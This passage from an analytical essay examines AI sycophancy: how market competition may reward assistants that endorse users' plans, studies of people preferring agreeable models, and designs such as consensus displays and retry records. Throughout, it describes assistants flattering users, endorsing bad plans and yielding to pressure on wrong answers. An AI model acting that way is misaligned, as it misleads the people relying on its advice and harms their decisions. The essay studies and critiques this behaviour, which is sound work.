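Now suppose that users also leave with 10% probability when they discover that a plan the assistant endorsed has gone badly. They discover this after 2% of questions with the candid assistant and 8% with the agreeable one. The candid assistant's losses rise to 1.2% + 0.2% = 1.4% per question, and the agreeable one's rise to 0.6% + 0.8% = 1.4%, so each ends up with half the users. The table shows the results for different discovery rates.

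| Bad results discovered, candid assistant | Bad results discovered, agreeable assistant | Agreeable assistant's final share |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 67% |
| 0.5% of cases | 2% of cases | 61% |
| 1% | 4% | 57% |
| 2% | 8% | 50% |
| 4% | 16% | 42% |

The agreeable assistant has 30 percentage points fewer disagreements with users but 6 points more discovered failures. It keeps more users unless a discovered failure is at least five times as likely as a disagreement to drive a user away. A failure that loses a user her savings could easily meet that condition, but only if she discovers it and blames the assistant, which is less likely.

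A user would blame an assistant that gave her the wrong tax deadline. If it encouraged her to open a bakery that closes after two years, she may instead blame the landlord or the price of flour. By then she may also have forgotten which assistant encouraged her, or its maker may have replaced the model. Competition should therefore restrain agreement more in subjects where users discover mistakes quickly, such as tax or programming, than in career or relationship advice.

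Users are also more likely to discover that encouragement was wrong than that discouragement was. A woman who follows bad encouragement to open a bakery may see it fail. If an assistant talks her out of a bakery that would have thrived, she never finds out, and the company loses no customer over it. So if discovered failures were the only pressure on companies, they would have a reason to make their assistants too cautious. But companies can also lose users when their assistants disagree with them, which is a reason to make the assistants more encouraging, and nothing guarantees that these two pressures balance at good advice.

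### Do people reward agreement?

Researchers have tried to measure what the 2% leaving rate represents. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves as someone in a personal dispute whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns.

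People rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those who got the supportive model trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

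The comparison shows less about demand than those figures suggest. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that participants preferred the sycophantic models to more straightforward ones, but each person used only one version, so nobody chose between them. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told the critical model in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The supportive model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do. The experiment therefore compared roughly the usual level of agreement with condemnation. It had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

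Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline was the ordinary assistant, with no extra instructions. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. On one published test, the objective version agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%.

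After adjustment for differences between the groups, satisfaction on a five-point scale was 0.64 points lower with the objective version than with the baseline, respect was 0.78 points lower and trust was 0.52 points lower. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference on any of the three between the baseline and either sycophantic version. Approval therefore fell considerably when the assistant agreed 17 points less than the baseline, but did not detectably rise when it agreed 18 points more, though with about 50 people per version they could have missed a small gain. Approval also had little to do with reliability. When a simulated user kept pressing wrong answers, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

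This pattern would reconcile the results of two studies. Cheng and colleagues found a penalty for agreeing less than usual, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated an extra-sycophantic assistant no higher than an ordinary one. But this explanation combines experiments that used different models and topics, and disputing someone's view on plastic bags is quite different from telling her that she treated her sister badly.

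In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI in turn, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. But even the neutral AI was less affirming than an ordinary assistant, because a second step removed any validating language from its replies. Participants couldn't choose an ordinary assistant, so their preference could reflect a dislike of unusually cool answers, a taste for extra affirmation, or both.

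Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial that bears on whether people find out that advice was bad. They chose topics on which encouragement might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People assigned to the sycophantic AI kept rating its conversations as more helpful than those with the neutral AI, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They ended the trial less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. If the sycophantic AI contributed to that, it doesn't seem to have lowered their opinion of the AI. Three weeks may be too short for the effects of most bad advice to appear, and participants couldn't switch to a different AI.

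### What the penalty would do to the market

If users punish unusual candour but aren't more loyal to an assistant that agrees unusually often, the two-assistant example needs a third assistant with the usual endorsement rate. Suppose that rate is 55%, and this assistant has discovered failures in 5% of cases, halfway between the rates for the other two.

| Assistant | Users lost per 1,000 questions if nobody discovers failures | Users lost if they do |
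|---|---|---|
| Candid (endorses 40%) | 12 | 14 |
| Usual (55%) | 9 | 14 |
| Agreeable (70%) | 9 | 17 |

If users discover no failures, the usual assistant gains nothing by becoming more agreeable and loses customers by becoming more candid, so competition doesn't change how agreeable it is. If users discover even a few failures, the more agreeable assistant does worse than the usual one. For candour to be an advantage, users would have to discover failures about as often as in the earlier break-even case.

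This prediction is milder than a race to flatter, but it gives no reason to expect improvement. It also depends on what people are used to. If they judge an assistant against others they have tried, a company that is alone in making its assistant more candid is at a disadvantage. That disadvantage would shrink if its rivals did the same, and grow if assistants across the industry became more agreeable. Nobody seems to have tested whether people's sense of how much agreement is normal shifts in this way, and a test would need to run for months.

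### Being agreed with and feeling understood

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it disagreed. They had instructed it to stay respectful, but people still found it less respectful. If people mostly disliked the way it disagreed, a company could keep its customers by delivering the same advice more kindly.

Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately in one experiment. Replies sounded either like a close friend or like a machine, and each tone came in a supportive and a critical version. Agreement raised quality ratings and people's willingness to return, while the friendly tone had no detectable effect on either. Tone did matter a little for moral trust, the belief that the adviser has integrity. Agreement increased this trust less when the reply was warm, which suggests that a friendly critic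 may win back some trust, though that result was only just statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their AIs identical instructions about tone, and most people still chose the affirming one, so a preference for a warm style can't explain everything.

A preference for agreement may not fully explain why people chose the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An assistant could show that it understands the bakery plan, including why the woman wants it so much, and still advise her against resigning.

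Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, come closest to testing this. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight dilemmas, including whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For a person who ranked independence above security, one adviser recommended leaving the job and cited independence, another recommended leaving but cited security, and the third recommended staying and cited independence.

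People asked whom they would consult about such a decision picked the third kind of adviser 40% of the time, the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons 31%, and the one that matched only the decision 29%. That looks like a mild preference for dissent. Two of the three advisers backed the decision that fit the person's values, and together they got 60% of the choices, compared with the 67% expected if people had picked at random. Park and colleagues also inferred that decision from the questionnaire rather than asking people what they wanted to do, and a person who values independence may still hope to hear that she should keep the steady job.

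The preference disappeared when people chose an adviser for new situations without seeing its answers first. The balance between the dissenting adviser and the one that matched them on both counts shifted by 12.9 points towards the matching adviser, leaving no adviser clearly ahead. People may welcome a well-argued objection when they can read it and ignore it, and worry more about an adviser's conclusions when they can't see them in advance.

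This is modestly encouraging for a company that wants to be candid and keep its users. An assistant could tell the woman that weekend sales would show her which products sell, and so improve her chances of running a bakery for the next twenty years. That is a reason not to resign now, but it starts from what she wants. But always arguing from the user's values could be a sales technique, since it could make bad advice more persuasive too.

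### Using several assistants

The two-assistant example assumes that people abandon one assistant for another, but someone with both apps on her phone can keep using both. Suppose she starts with one at random and alternates between them until one endorses her plan, with each answer independent of the others. The agreeable assistant, which endorses the plan 70% of the time, would supply about 68% of the answers she keeps, and the candid one, which endorses it 40% of the time, would supply the rest. The agreeable company would gain almost exactly the advantage it had when users switched for good, without either company losing an account.

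Her neighbour also has both apps, but he asks both every time and weighs the answers. He uses them equally, and over the years he might notice which one was right more often. Whether competition rewards agreement therefore depends less on how many people use several assistants than on how many of them stop at the first "yes". Counts of installed apps or paid subscriptions can't show that.

Switching assistants permanently has become easier. An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and past questions is more useful than one that starts from nothing, which gives people a reason to stay. But Anthropic and Google now let users bring those memories over from a rival. The user asks the old assistant for a summary of what it knows about her and gives that to the new one.

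Easier switching speeds up the competition without necessarily changing which assistant wins. In the original example, the shares would take about 38 questions per user to move halfway to their final values. If switching became so easy that every leaving rate doubled, they would take about 19, but the agreeable assistant would still end up with two-thirds of the users, because the final shares depend only on the ratio of the two leaving rates. Those shares would change if easier switching affected one reason for leaving more than the other. Irritation at a "no" is immediate and may fade by the next morning, so a tool that lets people act on it within minutes could favour the agreeable assistant. Someone leaving because their business has failed would probably switch even if it took an hour, so the tool would make less difference to them.

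Importing a user profile into a new assistant may also carry over some of the agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that most models went along with users' mistakes more often after reading a description of the user. Someone who leaves a flattering assistant for a franker one might do better not to import her profile.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The best-known case of users demanding an assistant back involved a single company. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

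The protest shows that some customers can get a company to reverse a decision quickly when they dislike a new model. It is weaker evidence that they wanted agreement, because OpenAI had changed the model's style, abilities and level of flattery all at once, and some people had grown attached to GPT-4o or built their work around it. OpenAI said those who wanted it back liked its conversational style and warmth, and needed more time to move creative work to a newer model. But a user who missed being flattered might well have called it warmth, so we can't tell from these reasons which of the two users missed.

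The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret. It suggests that demand for GPT-4o was small once the protest had died down, which fits the finding that people don't seek out more agreement than they usually get. But it understates demand, because free users couldn't select GPT-4o after its return and paying users had to choose it over the default. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI withdrew the model anyway, so customers don't always get the manner they want from an assistant, even when many of them are willing to pay.

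## Whether showing how far the answers agree would help

The woman with the bakery plan collected three answers one at a time and told her husband about the one she liked. An assistant could instead generate several answers to her question and show how many backed the plan. If she had seen that seven out of ten advised her to keep her job, she would have had a rough estimate of the endorsement rate, which a single answer can't give. She would also have found it harder to forget the answers that opposed the plan.

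### From several answers to a count

A consensus display generates several answers, from one model or many, and shows how far they agree. For the bakery, the software could work like this:

1. It sends her question to the model ten times, each time in a new chat, so that no answer influences another.
2. A second model sorts the answers by what they recommend.
3. The screen shows the counts, such as seven for keeping the job and three for resigning.
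4. Below the counts, it shows the best-argued answer from the smaller group, so that she can check whether it makes a point the others missed.

Many answers will be neither a yes nor a no, which makes them harder to sort. An assistant might advise her to go part-time, or to resign once she has signed a lease. If three answers back the plan, three oppose it and four back it with conditions, the software could count seven answers in favour, or seven that aren't a plain yes. Grouping the conditional answers separately would avoid this, especially if the display listed the conditions.

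The last step fails if all ten answers agree. The software could then ask a model to argue the other side, but it would have to label the result as an argument made on request. Otherwise she might think one of the ten answers had supported that side.

Counting answers began as a way to make models more accurate. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, mainly for problems with a single correct answer, such as arithmetic. The model works through a problem several times, and the software keeps the most common final answer. This helps if correct reasoning repeatedly leads to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. The size of the majority also gives a rough measure of the model's confidence in its answer.

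Farquhar and colleagues used a related idea in 2024 to detect answers that a model has made up. Two answers can make the same claim in different words, so their method puts answers in one group if each implies the other. It then calculates the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. In its simplest form, if group k contains a share p_k of the answers, the entropy is

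H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

If all ten answers fall in one group, the entropy is 0. An 8–2 split gives 0.50 and a 5–5 split gives 0.69. A high value suggests that the model's answer is arbitrary, but a low value doesn't mean the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Entropy also doesn't show which answer is more common, since eight to two for the bakery has the same entropy as eight to two against it.

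Researchers were still using repeated sampling as a check in 2026, but in the repetition studies, repeated answers mostly had the same conclusion. If advice is similarly stable, ten answers from one model will often split 10–0 or 9–1. The woman would then learn that retrying is unlikely to change the conclusion, but she would learn little about whether it is right.

### What a count is worth

With the assistant that endorses 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, the case for a display looks overwhelming. Ten hidden retries get at least one yes for 97% of bad plans. If she had to report all ten answers, a bad plan would get eight or more endorsements only about once in 630 displays, while 68% of good plans would. The likelihood ratio for exactly eight endorsements is

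(0.8^8 × 0.2^2) / (0.3^8 × 0.7^2) ≈ 209

That raises the probability that the plan is good from 50% to 99.5%.

The calculation gives more certainty than anyone should have about a bakery. It assumes that each answer is a fresh judgement and that every bad plan has the same 30% chance each time. The table shows the results under other assumptions, including two assistants from the discussion of hidden retries and two cases in which her wording affects the answers.

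| How the assistant behaves | Answers in favour | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| It endorses every bad plan 30% of the time | 8 of 10 | 209 | 99.5% |
| It never endorses half of the bad plans and endorses the others 60% of the time | 8 of 10 | 5.0 | 83% |
| It gives the same verdict on a plan every time | 10 of 10 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Her wording raises the rate for bad plans to 75% | 8 of 10 | 1.07 | 52% |
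| Her wording raises the rates to 95% for good plans and 75% for bad ones | 8 of 10 | 0.27 | 21% |

In the second row, eight endorsements rule out the plans that the assistant never endorses, but they don't distinguish well between good plans and those with a hidden flaw. In the third row, ten answers are no more informative than one. Sampling more answers averages out the assistant's random variation but doesn't correct its misjudgements.

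The last two rows are more worrying, because people often reveal in their question which answer they want. If a hopeful description makes the assistant endorse 75% of bad plans, she learns almost nothing from eight endorsements out of ten. If it also raises the rate for good plans to 95%, eight out of ten is a reason for doubt, because a good plan would usually get nine or ten. To interpret a count, she would need to know how many endorsements other plans get when people describe them just as hopefully.

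A display could then do more harm than a single answer. If each answer has a 75% chance of endorsing a bad plan, at least eight out of ten will endorse it in 53% of displays. Her husband would probably find "eight out of ten answers were in favour" more convincing than "I asked an AI".

### Taking the hope out of the question

The software therefore has to deal with slanted wording before it samples any answers. It could rewrite the question to keep the facts, such as a year's savings and a salaried job, and leave out the ten years of longing. It could also ignore whatever the assistant has stored about her, since a profile of the user can make an assistant more agreeable. But a strict rewrite might also remove relevant facts, such as how much she dislikes her job. She would need to check and correct the new version, and she could put some of the slant back when she did.

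The software could also send five copies of her question as she wrote it and five with the slant reversed, suggesting she would rather stay. In another invented example, the assistant endorses 80% of good plans and 75% of bad ones when she sounds keen, and 60% of good plans and 15% of bad ones when she sounds reluctant. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 for the keen version and 4 for the reluctant one.

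Suppose she gets four endorsements out of five for the keen version and one out of five for the reluctant one. The keen answers have a combined ratio of about 1.04 and the reluctant ones about 0.20, so the probability that the plan is good falls to about 17%. A display that added the two counts together would mislead her, because five out of ten looks like a toss-up. If it showed them separately, she could also see that the assistant's advice depends heavily on what she seems to want.

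### Asking several models at once

Perplexity, an AI search company, and Microsoft both offer a feature called Model Council, which puts one question to several models. In Perplexity's version, three models answer at once, according to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*. Another model then reads their answers, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single response noting where they agreed and differed. *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* reports that the feature launched for subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0.

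Microsoft's version is part of Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant, and is available to customers in an early-access programme. Microsoft says Researcher runs the question through GPT and Claude and keeps each model's full report. It adds a summary of where the reports agree, where they differ and what appears in only one of them. The user can then "choose the output" or combine the two.

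In both products every model gets the same question, including any slant in it. Adding models also helps less when their judgements aren't independent. If three independent assistants with the 80% and 30% rates all endorse the bakery, the likelihood ratio is (0.8 / 0.3)³, or about 19, and the plan has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose instead that the three share a single judgement half the time, perhaps because they learned from the same articles about small businesses, and judge independently the rest of the time. The ratio is then about 4.0, and the chance is 80%.

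### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They first compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

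Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. On Helm, pairs from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often, after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Accuracy made a bigger difference, and the most accurate models shared the most errors. A user who picks the leading assistant from each of three companies may therefore get the ones most likely to make the same mistakes. Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too.

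Shared errors also affect the model that writes the summary. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because mistakes that matched its own were marked correct. The overrating was especially strong for models from the same company. A summarising model that has to resolve a conflict could also accept a mistake it shares, and the user would see a settled answer instead of a disagreement that would have been a useful warning.

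Questions about the future are closer to the bakery. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

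independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.78, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would be worth less than 1.3.

The correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models' reasoning is. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be wrong by the same amount each time. Some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. The outcomes of some questions may also have been in the models' training data. But a bakery's survival is also hard to predict, and asking more models won't reveal whether a rival will open across the street.

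The overlap between models also limits what someone can gain by switching between them in search of a yes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers had chosen independently and at random, all 20 would have rejected about 0.3% of applicants. With the models, all 20 rejected about 20%, though some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any good judge would have rejected.

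### Similar wording and similar advice

Other research compares what models write when there is no correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the responses were, with unrelated texts scoring close to 0 and identical ones scoring 1. Average scores for responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced some of the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity.

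The scores don't show that the models would give the same advice. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study used unrelated texts as its baseline. They looked at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. An answer telling the woman to resign and one telling her to stay would both discuss her savings, her salary and the price of ovens, so they could easily score that high. Software that grouped answers by this kind of similarity might count them as agreeing.

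Some of the effect remains despite the criticism, since the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the responses compared it to a river, but others used pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Prompts designed to bring out variety made the responses measurably more diverse. If advice works the same way, sampling more answers or asking for minority opinions could bring those opinions into a display.

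### How people respond to agreement

Even a carefully built count will mislead people who give it too much weight. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photos, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the overall verdict, while others saw all three. The researchers selected cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the photo and specification verdicts matched, so a match was no reason to trust the overall verdict more.

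When the two verdicts matched, participants who could see this trusted the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% among those who saw only the overall verdict, and rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made almost no difference.

Participants still made 3.8 percentage points more correct decisions on the matching cars, because the AI was right three times out of four. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, seeing the match would lead to fewer correct decisions once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Nobody knows whether assistants are right that often about resigning. The study didn't test repeated answers or rival models, but its matching verdicts came from a single model, as ten samples from one assistant would.

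Agreement was a better guide in the experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). It involved 348 people in Japan, 260 of them in a study that varied the number of AI advisers. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered alone first, then again after reading advice from one, three or five AIs. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

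People with three advisers got 73.7% of the income predictions right, compared with 70.6% for people with one. Three advisers also helped with the dating predictions but made no clear difference to the reoffending predictions. Five advisers were not detectably better than one on any task. If independent advisers were each right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. Participants did worse than that, perhaps because the advisers had learned from the same data and shared errors, or because people didn't always follow the majority.

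When all three advisers contradicted a participant's first answer about income, the participant switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when the panel split two to one. Switching was often sensible, because unanimous panels tended to be right. But when a participant was right and most or all of the advisers were wrong, the participant kept the right answer only 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60% of the time if it was split. This supports showing the strongest dissent. Too much disagreement was less helpful, since people with five advisers did not detectably improve on their first answers when the panel split three to two.

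Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, found a similar pattern with passages of text. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages written by ChatGPT and edited by the researchers. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Nineteen people knew the right answer but saw only wrong passages, and 18 of them gave the wrong answer at the end. The final question was partly a test of what they had read, so some may have been repeating the passage rather than saying what they believed.

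When the passages contradicted each other, people rated the AI as less capable but understood the material slightly better, after adjusting for how many passages were correct. Several said the conflict made them stop and think. The gain in understanding was clear with two passages but not with three. This suggests keeping the display short, perhaps with a count of the answers on each side and one example from each. The finding may not apply to career advice, though, because a question about a career is harder to settle than one about Nobel prizes.

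### When the display becomes a menu

Showing ten answers at once could make it easier for a person to find the advice they want. If at least one answer supports the bakery, the woman can find it without retrying.

One remark in a small study shows how this could happen. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, almost all students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question and sets of ten answers to it. Questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the model seemed found no significant overall difference between the formats. In interviews, several people said they had checked the ten answers against one another. But one of the four people with a question about work-life balance said that seeing more answers increased their trust, because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". Another of the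 four was bothered by the conflicting advice.

One comment can't show how common this is. The participant wasn't hoping for permission to do anything, but the comment does describe how a menu would work for someone who was. Microsoft's invitation to choose an output carries a similar risk if a user applies it to a personal decision, although a person combining two research reports has good reasons to choose.

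Showing the strongest dissent may also backfire. If seven answers advise the woman to keep her job, the display will show her the best-argued case for resigning. That case could be more persuasive than any approval she would have found by regenerating, and she could send it to her husband without the count of answers against it. The feature could still help people whose plans get too much support. If seven answers had backed her resignation, she would have seen the best objection to it, which is what she most needed to read.

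Still, a person who shops for an answer from a display has to ignore the count on the screen. Someone who stops at the first yes never learns how many of the next seven answers would have been refusals. The display shows her this, and she may find it hard to dismiss the first assistant as too cautious when six other answers reached the same conclusion. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the layout. Showing ten full answers side by side makes it easy to choose one. Putting a count at the top, with the individual answers behind a link, makes the overall result harder to miss.

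Researchers could adapt the experiment proposed for retries by giving the same answers to different people in different layouts. They would prepare ten answers about each participant's decision and choose at random whether seven opposed or seven supported the option the participant favoured. One group would see one of the ten answers, with a button for more. Another group would see all ten in full without a count of how many took each side, and a third would see the count and the best answer from each side. Everyone would then summarise the advice for someone affected by the decision and choose what to forward.

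The most important comparison is between the second and third groups when most answers opposed what the participant wanted. If people who saw the ten full answers relayed only a favourable one more often than people who saw the count, showing the full answers would be encouraging them to pick the advice they wanted. If the rates were 40% and 25%, the researchers would need about 150 people in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to recruit about 300 people per layout, because only half of the participants would get a set of answers that opposed them. Comparing these groups with the button group would show whether either display improves on what people have now.

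Participants should also be free to reword the question and run the display again. If the assistant endorses a bad plan 30% of the time, a second set of ten answers with the original wording would almost never include at least eight endorsements. If rewording raised that rate to 75%, a set of ten would include at least eight about half the time, and the participant could forward the new count without mentioning the first.

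## Whether recording the retries would help

The woman with the bakery plan could still run a consensus display twice and forward only the count she preferred. A retry record would show both runs, because it lists the prompts and models tried, their order and which answer the user kept. Her husband could then take the refusals into account, if the record was complete and he looked at it.

### What her husband would learn

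Take again the assistant that endorses 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, with each answer a fresh draw. If the first endorsement comes on try number k, the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence is

(0.8 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.7)^(k − 1)

so each earlier refusal cuts the ratio to about 29% of what it was. The table follows 200 plans, half of them good, whose owners ask up to three times and stop at the first "yes".

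| Try that produced the "yes" | Good plans, on average | Bad plans, on average | Probability that the plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Second | 16 | 21 | 43% |
| Third | 3.2 | 14.7 | 18% |
| Not known | 99.2 | 65.7 | 60% |

Without a record, the husband has to give all these endorsements the same estimate, 60%. His wife's endorsement came on the third try, so a record would lower his estimate to 18%. But two-thirds of the endorsements came on the first try, and a record would raise the estimate for those to 73%.

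Most people with an endorsement would therefore gain by showing their records, which could put pressure on the rest. Suppose everyone who got a "yes" on the first try shows a record. An endorsement without a record must then have taken two or three tries, which puts the plan at 35%. People who needed two tries would now do better to show their records and get 43%. That leaves only those who needed three, so a missing record reveals how many tries they took. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the husband knows that his wife could have shown him a record, and if she can't edit it.

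Recording the number of tries isn't always enough. If she corrected a mistake about her savings before the third try, the two refusals should count for less. If all she added was how much she wanted the bakery, he should discount the "yes". He would need to see the prompts to know which she did. Assistants mostly reach the same conclusion when the question stays the same, so a "yes" after two refusals will often follow a change of wording or model.

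### Four designs

Designers could build a retry record for at least four different readers:

| Design | What it stores | Who reads it | Whom it could restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private counter | The number of answers and which way each one pointed | The user | Someone who forgets or plays down unwelcome answers |
| Attached history | Every prompt, answer and model, in order | Anyone who receives the answer | Someone who presents a favourable answer to others |
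| Organisation's audit log | All chats on work accounts, with names and times | Managers, auditors or a board secretary | Employees who attach AI assessments to proposals |
| Provider's internal log | Retries and kept answers across all users | The provider's staff and perhaps outside auditors | The provider |

A private counter above the chat reading "3 answers: 2 against, 1 in favour" might make it harder for the wife to tell herself that the AI was in favour, but it would do nothing for her husband. An attached history would show him the answers against as well as the one in favour. It would also show him whatever she typed in the attempts she discarded, which might include things about her job or marriage that she hadn't told him.

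A board secretary could use an audit log to check the attempts behind a proposal, but the log wouldn't include any made on a personal phone. A provider's log would cover far more people, but the husband would learn nothing about his wife from it. Outsiders could restrain the provider by using its log to check a published retry ratio, or to check that retries after unwelcome advice weren't going into training.

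### What assistants already keep

Most of the data needed to record retries already exists. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that most consumer and business platforms save prompt histories, and says that a user who can retrieve or export them probably has legal control of them. Anthropic told Claude's users in its February 2025 privacy policy that it collected both their inputs and Claude's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic also give administrators at large business customers an interface for exporting employees' chats.

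Chat software doesn't mark which saved chats were attempts at the same question, so a saved history isn't a record of retries by itself. It may also be missing regenerated answers and temporary chats. An honest user could still compile a fairly good record by hand, but someone who wanted to leave out an answer could share a link to a different answer instead.

### A judge who published his attempts

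One American judge has voluntarily published a record of this kind. In *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would lengthen the robber's sentence. The court held that earlier decisions required it to say yes. Judge Newsom agreed that those decisions were binding but thought them wrong, and wrote separately about asking AI models what the phrase means.

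ChatGPT's definition fitted Newsom's own view, but he explained that he didn't want to seize on it just because it "matched my priors". He put the same question to Claude, which gave much the same answer, then asked Claude again and noticed small differences. He disclosed that he had asked the second time in the same chat, which might have affected the answer. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time, and printed all 30 answers in an appendix.

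Newsom kept asking after getting an answer he liked, which is the reverse of shopping for advice. His appendix also lets readers check his conclusion that the models' definitions consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as an example of restraint, and blocking a path arguably needs neither. A reader who thought the robber had restrained the cashier could cite those four answers.

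All 30 answers in the appendix respond to one wording, so adding more would not show whether a different question would change them. Newsom asked for the phrase's ordinary meaning, but he acknowledged that other researchers describe the facts of a case and ask the model to decide it, which might have produced different answers. Readers also have to trust that he printed every answer, although he had little to gain by leaving any out, since he voted to uphold the sentence anyway.

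### Records in auditing, medicine and research

Regulators have dealt with similar problems by requiring disclosure. When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must report the change publicly on Form 8-K within four business days, according to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. PLI's *The Mysteries of Form 10-K Item 9 and Reporting Auditor Changes* explains that the change can't wait for a periodic report because of the risk of opinion shopping. The company must also disclose disagreements with the old auditor going back two financial years, according to staff guidance from the SEC, the US securities regulator. If it consulted the new auditor about a matter it had disputed with the old one, it must disclose that too, according to *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*.

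The SEC (2008) explains that, under Item 4.01 of the form, the company must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of the change. The closest equivalent for AI advice would be to attach the first assistant's answer in full, so that the husband doesn't have to rely on his wife's summary of it. But the auditing rules cover only the firms that a company dismisses and hires, not those it sounds out and never hires, and a person with three assistants on her phone is closer to the company sounding out firms. It is also hard to measure how much shopping the rules prevent, because they apply to every listed company at once.

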